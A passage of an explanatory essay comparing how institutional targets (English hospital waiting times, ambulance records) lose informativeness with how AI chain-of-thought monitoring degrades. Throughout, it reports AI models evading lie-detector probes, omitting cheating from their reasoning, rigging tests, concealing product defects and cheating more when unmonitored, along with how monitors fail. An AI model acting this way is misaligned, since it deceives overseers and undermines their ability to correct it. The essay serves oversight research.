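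OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra broke sharply with this trend. On mathematics problems, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the jump from about six minutes to about 40. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* uses a wider set of tasks and puts the figure at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly everything in the set. The same researchers had forecast from data up to April 2026 that models could pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 by the end of the decade. In its assessment before Astra's release, AISI cautioned that the model might have seen some of the mathematics problems in training, which would inflate its result. Different sets of tasks agree, so this is less likely to explain the whole jump.

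OpenAI found that better pretraining increases this ability. During pretraining, a model learns to predict each token of a text from the tokens before it. Perplexity measures how well it does this:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*)

Here *N* is the number of tokens and *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing at random among ten options. Lower perplexity means better prediction. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, argues that improvements in perplexity consistently increase what models can do without written reasoning, and asks all leading developers to publish this relationship for their own models. One plausible reason for the increase is that people often write down a result without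 the working behind it, so a model has to do some of that working internally to predict the result.

A model's architecture can also increase its ability to reason without writing its steps down. Astra uses a limited amount of recurrent depth, which means that the same text passes through some layers more than once, so the model can take more steps before it has to write something. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, outside researchers were alarmed by the first news reports of this. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the longest chain of steps in the company's current models was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. OpenAI believes that recurrent depth has done little to make Astra harder to monitor, but a developer that used much more of it could make written reasoning largely unnecessary.

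Neither change requires anyone to read the chain of thought. Developers want lower perplexity because it makes models better at nearly everything, and as a side effect the models write out less of their reasoning. Similarly, an experienced accountant who no longer needs to write out sums leaves an auditor less to check, even with nothing to hide.

### Controlling what the reasoning includes

A model that still needs to write out its reasoning might be able to control what it includes. Controllability is how well a model can follow instructions about the form or content of its chain of thought. OpenAI's March 2026 study added such instructions to existing test questions to make more than 13,000 tasks, and no leading model scored above 15.4%. The models often wrote that they were failing to follow the instruction, then continued to fail.

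Larger models had slightly more control, but models that reasoned for longer had less. Reinforcement learning also seemed to reduce control. One small open model's score fell more than tenfold during training on mathematics. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk at that point, but said it did not know why the scores were so low or whether they would stay low.

They rose within months. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's comparison of three of its models on chains of thought of similar length (750 to 1,250 tokens).

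| Model | Chains of thought that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

Astra also tends to write less than earlier models on the same task. Shorter reasoning is easier to control, so the practical difference is probably larger than these figures show.

The effect of reinforcement learning had also reversed. Tomek Korbak, who worked on the March study, said that Astra's controllability increased during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models. OpenAI's November study also found that reinforcement learning can increase control, as can training on text generated by other models. These findings do not necessarily contradict the March result, because the small model practised only mathematics, where following instructions about wording is not rewarded. Newer models also train on tasks that involve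 tools, people and other AI systems. Pachocki's explanation is that reasoning is increasingly mixed with this kind of communication, much of which developers have to supervise. If he is right, some of the extra control could come from the indirect effect that Drori and colleagues described.

Leaving something out when told to is different from leaving it out unprompted. AISI also found that recent models were better than earlier ones at omitting specified content, though they still struggled to do so when their reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. 凤凰网科技 notes that AISI tested only explicit instructions and gave no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

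### From a forecast to a measured decline

AISI had predicted this kind of decline in May 2026. For *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, universities and other organisations, and reviewed the research literature. They examined five sources of information for overseers: a model's behaviour, its chain of thought, its activations, the form in which it stores memories, and training that encourages it to report honestly. For each, they looked at what current oversight depends on and how that could fail. They concluded that these foundations were likely to erode unless developers acted to preserve them.

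This was a forecast based on expert judgement, and experts who work on oversight may be especially alert to ways oversight could fail. The decline that Taylor and colleagues measured in AISI's later tests supports the forecast. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents those results alongside reports from other organisations. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly when misconduct is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out, but it sees no sign that the trends will reverse on their own.

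OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* acknowledges that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. This is more direct evidence of decoupling than either proxy, because it concerns what the model wrote. According to 凤凰网科技, Google has also acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors. Google's accidental penalty on reasoning cannot be the direct cause, since it affected a small training run separate from the released models.

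### How much of the decline did overseers cause?

OpenAI attributes Astra's lower monitorability to greater capability. It says it put no direct pressure on the chain of thought and that the change in architecture was not responsible. *Astra is hard to monitor* accepts that capability explains a large part of the decline but argues that something else must have contributed. If the time horizon without written reasoning had kept doubling every year, it would have reached about four minutes by September 2026, but the estimates for Astra are roughly four to ten times higher.

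However, an unexpectedly large change has several possible causes besides overseers, and most of them do not require anyone to act on the reasoning.

| Influence | Likely effect | Does anyone have to act on the reasoning? |
|---|---|---|
| Better pretraining | The model needs less written working | No |
| Recurrent depth | The model can do more steps before writing | No |
| Rewards for brevity | The monitor has less to read | No |
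| Model-generated training data | The model has more control over its reasoning | Only if developers select the data by its reasoning |
| Grading outputs | Reasoning changes along with the outputs | No, but they act on the output |
| Grading the reasoning | Reasoning omits what lowers the score | Yes |

Experiments by Anwar and colleagues confirm that more than one of these routes can make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. Their models had become less monitorable after training to shorten the reasoning, training against a monitor, or further training on artificial documents. Only training against a monitor involved acting on a reading. Additional training improved monitorability in all three cases, so a decline may be reversible even when it wasn't caused by penalising the reasoning.

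One pattern in Astra's results suggests that capability is not the only cause. *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that monitorability stayed almost perfect in some tests and fell mainly in those where the reasoning could count against the model, such as tests of destructive actions. A model that simply needed less written reasoning should write less about harmless and harmful actions alike, whereas training on outputs would mainly discourage reasoning that leads to answers people dislike. But the tests also differ in how much written reasoning they require, and the post acknowledges that capability could still be the only cause.

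The evidence that overseers caused the decline by acting directly on reasoning is weak. Penalties clearly cause decoupling in experiments, but the leading developers mostly avoid them, and the accidental exposures at Anthropic and OpenAI had little or no measurable effect. *Astra is hard to monitor* suggests that accidental exposure might explain why earlier Claude models had more control over their reasoning than OpenAI's models did, but the evidence for this is slight because the two companies' models differ in many other ways.

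Nobody has published a breakdown of the decline by cause, and much of the evidence comes from OpenAI, which would be embarrassed to find that it had trained its models to conceal misconduct. From the available evidence, growing capability and design choices probably account for nearly all of the improvement in solving problems without written reasoning, since penalising what a model writes seems unlikely to make it better at mathematics. The cause of the rise in controllability is less clear, but supervision of outputs could account for a meaningful part of the increase. Direct action on readings seems to have contributed little so far.

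A developer can therefore keep its promise not to penalise reasoning and still learn less from the reasoning. Its monitoring could then drift towards what Bromley and Powell call means–ends decoupling, with staff following the policy in full while it detects less and less. OpenAI now monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools, which takes significant computing power. This monitoring still serves its purpose, because monitors that see both actions and reasoning still work reliably, according to Korbak. But an auditor who checked only that the monitors were running would not notice if they became less reliable.

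## When does acting on a reading leave it informative?

Most of the measures in the earlier cases became less informative once somebody acted on them. If that always happened, an overseer could not use a reading without making it less informative. Some of the best evidence that it doesn't always happen comes from England's hospital targets, part of the same system that produced the altered ambulance times.

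### Shorter waits for planned care

In 2000 the English government announced that by March 2001 nobody should wait more than 18 months for a planned hospital admission, and that the limit would fall in stages to six months by the end of 2005. Scotland had shared England's health policy until 1999, but it kept a 12-month limit and did not threaten managers' jobs. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007) compared the two countries in *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* They subtracted the change in Scotland from the change in England to cancel out anything that affected both countries equally. By this measure, the targets reduced the proportion of listed patients waiting over six months by about 20%, and over a year by about 60%.

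That study could not look for side effects, but *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) did. It found that the average wait fell by 13 days relative to Scotland, and that the longest waits fell by much more.

| Possible harm | What happened in England |
|---|---|
| Hospitals treat fewer planned patients | Planned admissions rose by 11% relative to Scotland |
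| Hospitals neglect emergency patients | No detectable change in emergency admissions |
| Hospitals send patients home early | No detectable change in length of stay |
| Care gets worse | Deaths within 30 days of admission fell by 0.33 percentage points relative to Scotland, against an average of 1.7% |
| Hospitals take patients off the list | Suspensions and removals rose as hospitals came under more pressure |

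The last row is the main evidence of manipulation. A hospital could suspend a patient who was not ready for treatment, which stopped their waiting time from counting, or remove a patient who had died or gone elsewhere. Pressure from a target should not affect how often hospitals do either. Propper and colleagues measured that pressure as the share of a hospital's waiting patients who would exceed the limit unless it treated them that quarter. For each extra percentage point, the average hospital admitted about 40 more patients a quarter, but also removed about 14 more and suspended about 8 more. The list therefore shortened partly through removals and suspensions, though extra treatment contributed more.

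Propper and colleagues conclude that the suspensions and removals probably reflected better management of the lists, or were too few to affect patients' health overall. But the death rates they used cover only patients treated in hospital, and a removed patient may have received no hospital treatment. *You Don't Always Get What You Want*, from the health economics research organisation OHE, describes contrary evidence on quality, from a study in which the targets shortened waits but raised readmission rates.

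Waits did not show a threshold effect, in which they pile up just below the limit. One likely reason is that the limit fell every year, so a patient left waiting just under one year's limit would soon be over the next. The effect did appear under a later target, which stayed fixed at 18 weeks. Medical Xpress (2023) reports that it vanished only in 2020–21 and 2021–22, when most hospitals could not meet the target because of the pandemic. The researchers suspect that hospitals chose which patients to treat based on the target instead of need, although their study did not examine motives.

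### The four-hour target

Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, examined the target that nobody should spend more than four hours in an emergency department. They looked for gaming and for neglect of work the target did not cover, using data from all 155 English hospital trusts. Waits fell dramatically between 2003 and 2006, and they found no evidence of any of the harms critics had predicted.

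Kelman and Friedman's result is hard to reconcile with the reports of ambulances queuing outside hospitals, and with the patient survey that put 2004–05 performance 19 points below the official figure. Their result covers the whole country and makes it unlikely that most of the improvement came at the expense of other care, but it does not rule out gaming in some hospitals or gaming that their data could not reveal.

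Later records show both distortion and benefit. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, found a very large spike in departures at four hours in data from 2011 to 2013. They used the rest of the distribution to estimate how long patients would have waited without the target. Affected patients waited about 19 minutes less, or 21 minutes in the paper's 2019 version. Doctors also admitted more people, but these extra admissions involved so little treatment that many were probably placeholders to stop the clock. They raised payments to hospitals for inpatient care by about 5%.

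Yet deaths within 30 days fell by 14% among the affected patients. To find out why, Gruber and colleagues compared groups of patients. When they grouped patients by severity, deaths fell more in the groups whose waits were shortened more. When they grouped patients by how crowded the wards were, the target's effect on admission rates varied, but the fall in deaths hardly did. Shorter waits therefore seem to have saved lives, and the placeholder admissions probably did not.

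The 14% figure depends on the assumption that hospitals did not pick healthier patients to move through before the deadline. The patients' recorded characteristics support this assumption, but hospitals could have picked patients based on something not in the records. Other evidence that the four-hour standard reduced deaths is weak and inconsistent. Even so, a spike at a threshold is not enough to show that a target has failed.

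### Why these measures held up

The English results suggest, though only by inference, some conditions under which a measure can stay informative once it is used. One is that complying is easier than faking. English hospitals received more money in these years, and the government announced the waiting-list targets well in advance, which gave managers time to reorganise. Propper and colleagues suggest both as reasons for the policy's success, along with broad agreement that long waits were a problem. The King's Fund's *What does the NHS England review of waiting times mean* reports that performance against the four-hour standard declined dramatically when funding and staffing later came under pressure. The official figure showed that decline, so hospitals evidently could not fake the figure at will.

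A measure is also more likely to stay informative if it is close to the goal. Shorter waits are something patients want in themselves, whereas the public gains nothing when a burglar falsely confesses to a crime and the police count it as solved. A measure is harder to fake if it records a step that the work requires. For example, a hospital cannot keep shortening its waiting list for years without treating people.

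These conditions make honest reporting more likely but don't guarantee it. New Zealand had a very similar target of six hours, and hospitals in at least four districts gamed it, for instance by transferring patients to short-stay units that existed only in name.

### Is lying harder than telling the truth?

How hard it is for an AI model to learn to fake during training depends on how often attempts fail and how easily training can find one that succeeds. Cundy and Gleave (2025) varied both in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. They built about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question, a truthful reply and a reply that contradicted the facts. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks its AI assistant whether anything unusual has happened.

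Cundy and Gleave fitted a probe to 5% of the examples to detect lies, then used its verdicts when scoring the rest. A truthful reply earned 1 point, a lie that the probe caught lost 1, and a lie that it missed earned 2. The extra point represents human raters who prefer a pleasing falsehood when they cannot recognise it. If the probe catches a share *p* of lies, the average lie earns

2(1 − *p*) − *p* = 2 − 3*p*

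This equals the reward for honesty when *p* is one third. A model that chose its lies at random would therefore get more reward by being honest whenever the probe caught more than a third of them.

In practice the probe had to be much better than that. Models trained by reinforcement learning against a probe that caught fewer than about 70% of lies ended up lying in over 85% of their replies and nearly always evaded the probe. When the probe caught 95%, the trained model lied in only 8% of its replies. Against a 70% probe, a lie earns an average reward of −0.1, but an undetected lie earns 2. The average is misleading because reinforcement learning reinforces the lies that score best, so the model stops choosing its lies at random.

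The training method and the strength of the KL penalty also affected the result. One method trains the model on a fixed set of paired replies instead of its own attempts, so the model has little chance to learn what the probe misses. With realistic probes, models trained this way lied less than 25% of the time. The KL penalty discourages the model from moving away from its starting behaviour, which in this case was fairly honest. With a probe that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty pushed the rate of lying towards zero and a weak one let it rise to about 90%.

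The scores of the evasive replies resembled the pattern in ambulance response times. Almost all fell below the threshold for a flag, but many were much higher than the scores of truthful replies. An overseer who saw only the flags would have found nothing wrong, but one who saw all the scores could have noticed the change and lowered the threshold, though this would also have produced more false alarms.

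Cundy and Gleave recommend using probes this way only if the probes catch over 90% of lies, training uses little exploration and a strong KL penalty, and there is a separate monitor that plays no part in training. Leading developers would find some of these conditions hard to meet, because reinforcement learning relies on exploration and they tend to use weak KL penalties. Cundy and Gleave's experiments also used small models, the largest with eight billion parameters. Probes tend to be more accurate on larger models, but larger models may also learn from fewer successful lies. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026) reports that models can also learn to evade a deception probe in a more realistic programming setting.

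### Does the reward conflict with an honest account?

Google DeepMind researchers proposed a way to predict, before training, whether a reward will make a model's reasoning less informative. They divide the reward into a part that depends only on the output and a part that depends only on the text of the chain of thought. The output reward shapes the computation the model needs to do, and the reasoning reward shapes the words it writes. The prediction depends on whether the same text can earn a high reasoning reward and also describe the computation that earns a high output reward.

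| Relationship between the rewards | Example of a reward for the reasoning | Predicted effect on monitorability |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned: text that scores well also leads to better outputs | Points for logically sound steps | Stays high or improves |
| Orthogonal: some text can score well and still be accurate | Points for writing only in capital letters | Little or none |
| In conflict: text that scores well cannot be accurate | A penalty for mentioning cheating, when cheating earns the output reward | Falls |

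A model required to write in capitals can still say that it is about to rig the tests. But if it loses points for mentioning the rigging and gains points for doing it, it cannot score well on both while giving an accurate account.

The researchers tested these predictions with several pairs of rewards on two tasks. In one, a model tracked a series of coin flips, and in the other it inserted a hidden flaw into a program. Monitorability collapsed when the paired rewards conflicted and stayed high otherwise. Some harmful rewards didn't target misconduct, such as a length penalty in the coin task, which conflicted with the other reward because it forced the model to use abbreviations that a reader couldn't interpret with confidence.

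Conflicting rewards were also much harder for models to learn. The paper attributes this to models' strong tendency to write reasoning that describes what they are doing, which only strong pressure overcomes. This could help explain why some earlier experiments, and perhaps the accidental exposures at Anthropic and OpenAI, had little visible effect. Google's own accidental penalty fits the framework, since the model could still gain from a shortcut but lost points for writing about it.

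The framework is a more precise version of the idea that a measure should be close to the goal. Its weakness is that a developer has to know what kind of computation will earn the output reward. A penalty for planning to cheat doesn't conflict with that reward if the model can only pass the task honestly, but it does if the task has a flaw the model can exploit. Developers often discover such flaws only after training. OpenAI's coding agent moved from the first case towards the second, since the penalty helped at first but later produced cheating that the monitor missed.

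The framework also treats the output reward as acting only on the computation. Drori and colleagues found that rewarding outputs can also change the written reasoning, so a developer who avoids every conflicting reward for reasoning may still lose some information.

### Does the model need to write it down?

Researchers at Google DeepMind led by Scott Emmons argued in 2025 that monitoring works much better when a model cannot do a task without written reasoning. Where models did not mention a hint, their written reasoning may only have justified an answer they had already computed. In the team's own tests, which used tasks that required the reasoning, models struggled to evade monitors. Those models were in a similar position to a hospital that cannot keep shortening its waiting list without treating patients.

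In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026), Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues accept that finding but show that it does not extend to every task that needs reasoning. They gave small open models difficult classification problems, such as choosing among ten thyroid conditions from a patient's records. They kept only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of answering correctly without a chain of thought, so the chain of thought could not be justifying an answer the model already had.

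They then removed one fact at a time from the record. Let *p₁* be how often the model gives the right answer with the fact and *p₀* how often it does so without it. At least a share

*R* = (*p₁* − *p₀*)/*p₁*

of the right answers must have depended on the fact. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is right 50% of the time with the fact and 40% without it. The fact then mattered in at least a fifth of the right answers, and an informative chain of thought should mention its influence at least that often.

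For one model, Qwen3-8B, the patient's sex mattered in at least 19% of the correct answers, and an entry about a query over thyroxine, a thyroid hormone, mattered in at least 24%. The chain of thought almost never described either as an influence.

These facts might have affected the answer only after the reasoning was over. To check, Bürger and colleagues took chains of thought that the model had written without the fact and cut each one off where the model had settled on an answer. They added the fact to the record while holding the reasoning fixed. This reproduced only about 7% of the effect of the patient's sex and 14% of the effect of the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence must therefore have passed through the reasoning, even though a reader could not find it there.

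Bürger and colleagues explain why their results differ from Emmons's by distinguishing levels of necessity. A model may need written reasoning to reach an answer but not to take account of the factor a monitor is looking for. Or the factor may slightly influence many steps that are mainly about something else. They expect monitoring to become reliable only when the factor itself requires a long run of consecutive steps. Emmons's experiments probably met that standard, and an elaborate sabotage plan probably would too, but a bias that tips a hiring decision probably would not.

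This last expectation is still a hypothesis. The experiments used harmless tasks and models with at most 31 billion parameters, and the researchers do not know what kept the influence out of the text. Models are also learning to do more tasks without written reasoning.

Information theory explains why necessity is not enough. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, consider a property *Y* of the output *O*, such as whether a program cheats. If the property depends only on the output and the prompt *X*, the information that the chain of thought *Z* carries about the output has two parts:

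*I*(*O*; *Z* | *X*) = *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*) + *I*(*O*; *Z* | *Y*, *X*)

The first part is about whether the program cheats, and the second is about everything else, such as how the program is organised. If a model needs its reasoning to do a task, the total must be above zero, but all of it could be in the second part. Only the first part helps a monitor detect cheating. Anwar and colleagues prove that reading the reasoning can improve even an ideal monitor's accuracy by at most √(2*I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*)), with information measured in natural units. If that information is 0.02, the improvement is at most 20 percentage points.

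### Rewarding the reasoning for being informative

The penalties in earlier experiments rewarded reasoning that looked innocent. A developer could instead reward it for revealing what the model will do, whether that is good or bad. Anwar and colleagues' later paper, *Monitorability Is Trainable*, turns the quantity *I*(*O*; *Z* | *X*) into a training goal. For each prompt *x*, the model produces *n* pairs of a chain of thought *zᵢ* and an output *oᵢ*. Each pair earns

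*rᵢ* = (1/|*oᵢ*|) × [ln *P*(*oᵢ* | *x*, *zᵢ*) − ln((1/*n*) Σₖ *P*(*oᵢ* | *x*, *zₖ*))]

Here *P* is the probability that the model itself gives the output, and |*oᵢ*| is the output's length. Suppose there are four chains of thought, and an output has probability 0.8 after its own and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the others. The average is 0.3, so the bracket is ln(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98.

Training on the simple average could raise the score by improving chains of thought that were already informative. Anwar and colleagues therefore concentrate on the least informative three-quarters:

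maximise *R*(*θ*) subject to *D*(*π_θ* ‖ *π_ref*) ≤ *ε*

*R*(*θ*) is the average reward in that group. *D* measures how much the trained model *π_θ* differs from the original *π_ref* in its outputs after a particular chain of thought, and *ε* is the limit on that difference. The method needs no examples of misconduct or verdicts from a monitor, so training does not give the model a particular monitor to evade.

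They tried it on their three less monitorable models. One had shortened reasoning, one had learned to cheat on programming tasks while evading a monitor, and one was a customer-support model that had learned from artificial documents to conceal product defects.

| Model | Measure | Before the new training | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short reasoning | Rating of the reasoning, out of 4 | 3.48 | 3.66 |
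| Programming | Attempts that cheat | 86% | 27% |
| Programming | Genuine solutions | 11% | 49% |
| Programming | Cheating that the monitor catches | 1% | 37% |
| Customer support | Replies that deny a known defect | 56% | 25% |
| Customer support | Denials that the monitor catches | 40% | 93% |

The first model's rating had been 3.79 before it learned to be brief, so the new training recovered 56% of the loss on these science questions. It recovered 42% on a broader set of questions and 24% on competition mathematics, and kept about 70% to 80% of the saving in length. The programming results are more impressive, because the number of cheating cases the monitor missed would fall from about 850 to about 170 in 1,000 attempts.

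Most of that fall came from better conduct. When the researchers swapped chains of thought between the old and new models, the old model tended to write correct code after the new one's reasoning, so training had mainly made such reasoning more common. The monitor also got better at catching the remaining cheating, but it still missed nearly two-thirds of it.

The method also helped models that nobody had degraded. On three sets of harmful requests, two monitors and an activation probe all became better at predicting whether a model would respond safely. In one case, a monitor's balanced accuracy, which gives safe and unsafe responses equal weight, rose from 64% to 75%. More chains of thought also appeared to contain a step that affected the answer, but the samples were too small to establish this.

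### Could a model game this reward?

A model could score well by copying its final answer into its chain of thought, because the copy would reveal the output perfectly. A monitor that can already read the output would learn nothing new. Copying occurred in some experiments, but when Anwar and colleagues removed the copies they could detect and tested the monitors again, the results hardly changed. Longer reasoning does not explain most of the gains either. When they rewarded the programming model simply for writing more, until its reasoning was about as long, the monitor caught only 4% of the cheating.

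A private code is a more serious possibility, because the reward depends on what the model itself can read in the text. The limit *D* is meant to discourage this, and the experiments suggest it matters. Without it, the monitor caught 55% of the programming model's cheating, but its false alarms rose from 4% to 20% of honest attempts and genuine solutions fell to 21%. But the limit cannot remove a code the model had before this training began.

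The model could also add information that is true and readable but irrelevant to misconduct. The reward counts a detail about how a program is organised the same as an admission that the program cheats. Anwar and colleagues accept this because developers cannot list every kind of misconduct in advance, and in their experiments more information about the output generally helped monitors. A model under strong enough pressure might still find cases where it doesn't help.

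The information reward can at least partly offset a penalty that encourages concealment. In their earlier paper, Anwar and colleagues combined a similar reward with a monitor's verdict on mathematics problems where any negative answer passed as correct. With the monitor's verdict alone, the model learned to write reasoning that looked genuine and then give an answer that exploited the flaw. Adding the reward reduced this behaviour. But the models were small and the tasks had a known flaw, and Anwar and colleagues have not yet established whether the gains last through further training or withstand deliberate attempts at evasion.

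## Where does the comparison between institutions and AI systems break down?

The argument from institutions to AI systems needs five claims:

1. The reading is an imperfect stand-in for what the overseer wants to know.
2. The reading has consequences for the system that produces it.
3. There are ways to improve the reading without improving the conduct.
4. Someone or something finds those ways.
5. Nothing stops or reverses the change in time.

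If all five hold, the reading should become less informative. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, argue that the same pattern occurs in governments, companies, brains and evolution. In their account, a measure comes under pressure when scoring well on it has consequences and the system is complex enough to allow good scores without achieving the goal. Whether the measure then fails depends on what counteracts the pressure. The journal published their paper with 20 replies from researchers in several fields.

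The claim that readings are imperfect is the easiest to accept. Braganza (2022), in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, points out that people build measures with limited time and money. Before accepting a study, journal editors would like to know whether other researchers can replicate it, but that information doesn't exist yet. AI overseers have similar limits because they cannot follow everything a network computes.

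The claim that there will always be a way around the goal is less certain. John and colleagues suspect that such routes are more common in more complex systems, but say that this needs rigorous testing. Some readings also offer fewer routes, such as when a model needs its written reasoning to complete the task. The main differences between institutions and AI systems concern the other three claims.

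### Misleading reports that nobody intended

An ambulance manager who records a response in the ninth minute as one in the eighth knows what the record is for. John and colleagues argue that a measure can fail without anyone knowing what it is for. In many species of birds and fish, females prefer redder males. The red often comes from pigments called carotenoids, which many biologists consider a reliable sign of health. But some male fish make a different red pigment that may be easier to produce, and some male birds have feathers whose structure makes them look more colourful without extra pigment. Females can't always tell the difference. Males that looked redder had more offspring, whatever made them look that way, so the deception evolved without any animal planning it.

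Reinforcement learning can work similarly. OpenAI's penalised coding agent could have learned to leave its cheating out of its reasoning without intending to deceive anyone. Any attempts that happened to omit the cheating would have earned more reward, so training would have made them more common. A model can also omit an influence on its answer without having been penalised for mentioning it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined cases where a misleading hint had influenced an open-weight model's answer. In 11.8% of them, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged the influence.

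Institutions have two protections against cheating that fail when an AI system misleads unintentionally. Some officials refuse to cheat, but training can favour a misleading report without anyone deciding to mislead. Fraud investigators can look for evidence of a decision, such as an email or a conversation, but an unintended omission leaves no such evidence.

On the other hand, people can plan ahead. In his reply to the paper, the management scholar Mihnea Moldoveanu describes a salesperson who earns 10% commission on the first $1 million of sales in a quarter, 15% on the next million and 20% on the rest. Spreading $4 million of sales evenly over the year earns $400,000, but closing them all in one quarter earns $650,000. The salesperson can work this out without trying it first, whereas basic reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour the model has already produced. This limits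 the strategies a model can learn in training, but the limit weakens as models get better at reasoning about how they are graded.

Whether a misreport is intended also affects which remedies might work. The psychologists Tomer Ullman and Sophie Bridgers give the example of a tenant who is asked to do some weeding and pulls up three weeds, despite understanding the request. More detailed rules would only create more loopholes, so they suggest appealing to what both sides know the request meant. They do not expect this to work on a machine that simply optimises a score. Language models are trained by optimising a score, but they can also respond to an explanation. Hsu and Arnesen, for example, improved models' conduct by telling them what a safety test was for. However, an explanation in the prompt does not change which behaviour training rewards.

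The institutional record probably understates this part of the risk. Bevan and Hood thought a target regime was reasonably safe if most people were honest and stayed that way, but AI training has no direct equivalent of a workforce that starts out honest and resists the incentive to game the targets.

### Running the same system again

An auditor cannot rerun a company's year without its bonus scheme to see what accounts it would have filed, but an overseer with a model's weights can run a similar experiment. Researchers have restarted a model partway through its reasoning, removed one fact from its prompt, and weakened patterns in its activations. They can also compare versions of a model from before and after a penalty. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, further training partly reversed a model's concealment.

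*Propensities Please* (2026) describes an attempt to expose models that behave well only when they appear to be monitored. The researchers trained a model further on artificial documents and compared its behavior with and without a cue that it was being monitored. In one setting, cheating without the cue rose from 39% of attempts to 100%, but cheating with the cue also rose, from 3% to 32%. The training therefore made the gap easier to see but also weakened the model's response to oversight, which shows that altering a system to test it can change the behavior being tested.

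An overseer can also keep an unchanged copy of the model and take readings from that. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) notes that many experiments on training with probes use such a frozen copy. Training can change the text that the copy processes, but not how the copy processes it. This is a little like having a company's former accountants, who never worked under the bonus scheme, examine its new books. The paper instead takes readings from the model as it trains, which it considers the most realistic setting for large-scale use. Experiments with frozen copies may therefore make probes look harder to evade than they would be in practice.

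This access makes decoupling less likely to last unnoticed than the institutional record suggests, but only for people who have the access. According to *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026), American state laws require developers to report safety incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. An outside regulator could have less evidence than Ecuador's tax authority, which at least had purchase lists from a company's customers.

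### When the overseer also makes the system

The English government chose the hospitals' targets and the penalties for missing them, but it did not create the managers or decide how much they cared about keeping their jobs. An AI developer has far more control over the model it trains. Braganza argues that any measure in a competitive society becomes a target for the people competing. This need not happen within a training run, because the developer can read a monitor's flags without using them to score the model or choose between versions.

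This control is valuable because nobody knows beforehand how much optimisation pressure a measure can withstand. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that developers cannot locate the point where further optimisation becomes harmful, because they cannot express the true goal mathematically. It concludes that they need to limit the pressure. A developer can set such a limit but may fail to keep to it, as the accidental penalties and exposures at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI show.

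However, a developer may also benefit from a misleadingly good reading. In another reply, Watve describes what happens when several parties gain from inflating the same measure, as when a scientific journal and its authors both benefit from a rise in the journal's impact factor, a score based on citations. A tax authority has a reason to look for false returns because it loses money on them, but an AI developer that publishes low flag counts may lose nothing from a false reading until the misconduct becomes visible.

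Competition can limit this problem within companies. John and colleagues give the example of a sales department that inflates its revenue figures. If this does enough damage, the company may go bankrupt, so its managers have a reason to check. Customers put some of the same pressure on AI developers because they will notice if a model's code doesn't work, but they are much less likely to notice if misconduct no longer appears in its reasoning. Market pressure therefore probably protects the quality of a model's output better than its transparency.

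Decoupling has so far been less likely in AI systems than in an institution with similar stakes, because developers shape their models through training and the leading ones have mostly avoided penalising the models' reasoning. This depends on developers continuing to avoid it even when they have commercial reasons to do it.

### Colleagues, norms and identical copies

Most doctors want to diagnose their patients correctly, whatever a target rewards. John and colleagues accept that professional norms and interest in the work can keep people from gaming a measure. They also mention an experiment that Fernández-Dols cited in a reply. Participants gamed instructions that seemed arbitrary but stopped when the instructions were clear and fair.

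Developers can train a model to follow norms similar to a doctor's professional standards, but training that rewards high scores adjusts the same weights that those norms depend on. A hospital target can also weaken a doctor's standards, as Bevan and Hood feared, but only through the doctor's own choices and experience, and colleagues may object.

Colleagues can also report what they see. If 20 employees know about a false record and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one will do so is 64%. Now suppose the workers are 20 copies of one model, and there is a 5% chance that training has made that model report false records. Either all the copies will report the record or none will, so the chance of a report is still 5%. Real copies vary somewhat, because they see different parts of the work and their outputs are partly random, but they still provide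 much less protection than 20 people with different histories.

In a reply, Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues argue more generally for diversity, recommending that AI systems with different objectives and ways of working be kept. If every program in a population always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors, a program that always plays paper will quickly take over. A more varied population has no single weakness of this kind.

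Sharing weights also has some advantages. A model has no career to protect when it reports a problem, whereas a human whistleblower may lose a job or friends. Correcting a fault in the weights also corrects it in every copy. These advantages help mainly after someone discovers the problem. Until then, weaker social restraints make decoupling more likely than the record of hospitals and schools suggests.

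### How many attempts it takes

Suppose one attempt in 10,000 happens to find a way to score well on a measure without behaving well. If 155 hospital trusts each make one such attempt a year, the chance that any of them finds it within ten years is about 14%. A training run with 100,000 attempts would find it ten times on average, and the chance of missing it altogether is less than one in 20,000. The real difference is smaller, because people do not search blindly and they copy one another's tricks. But training can also reinforce an accidental success immediately.

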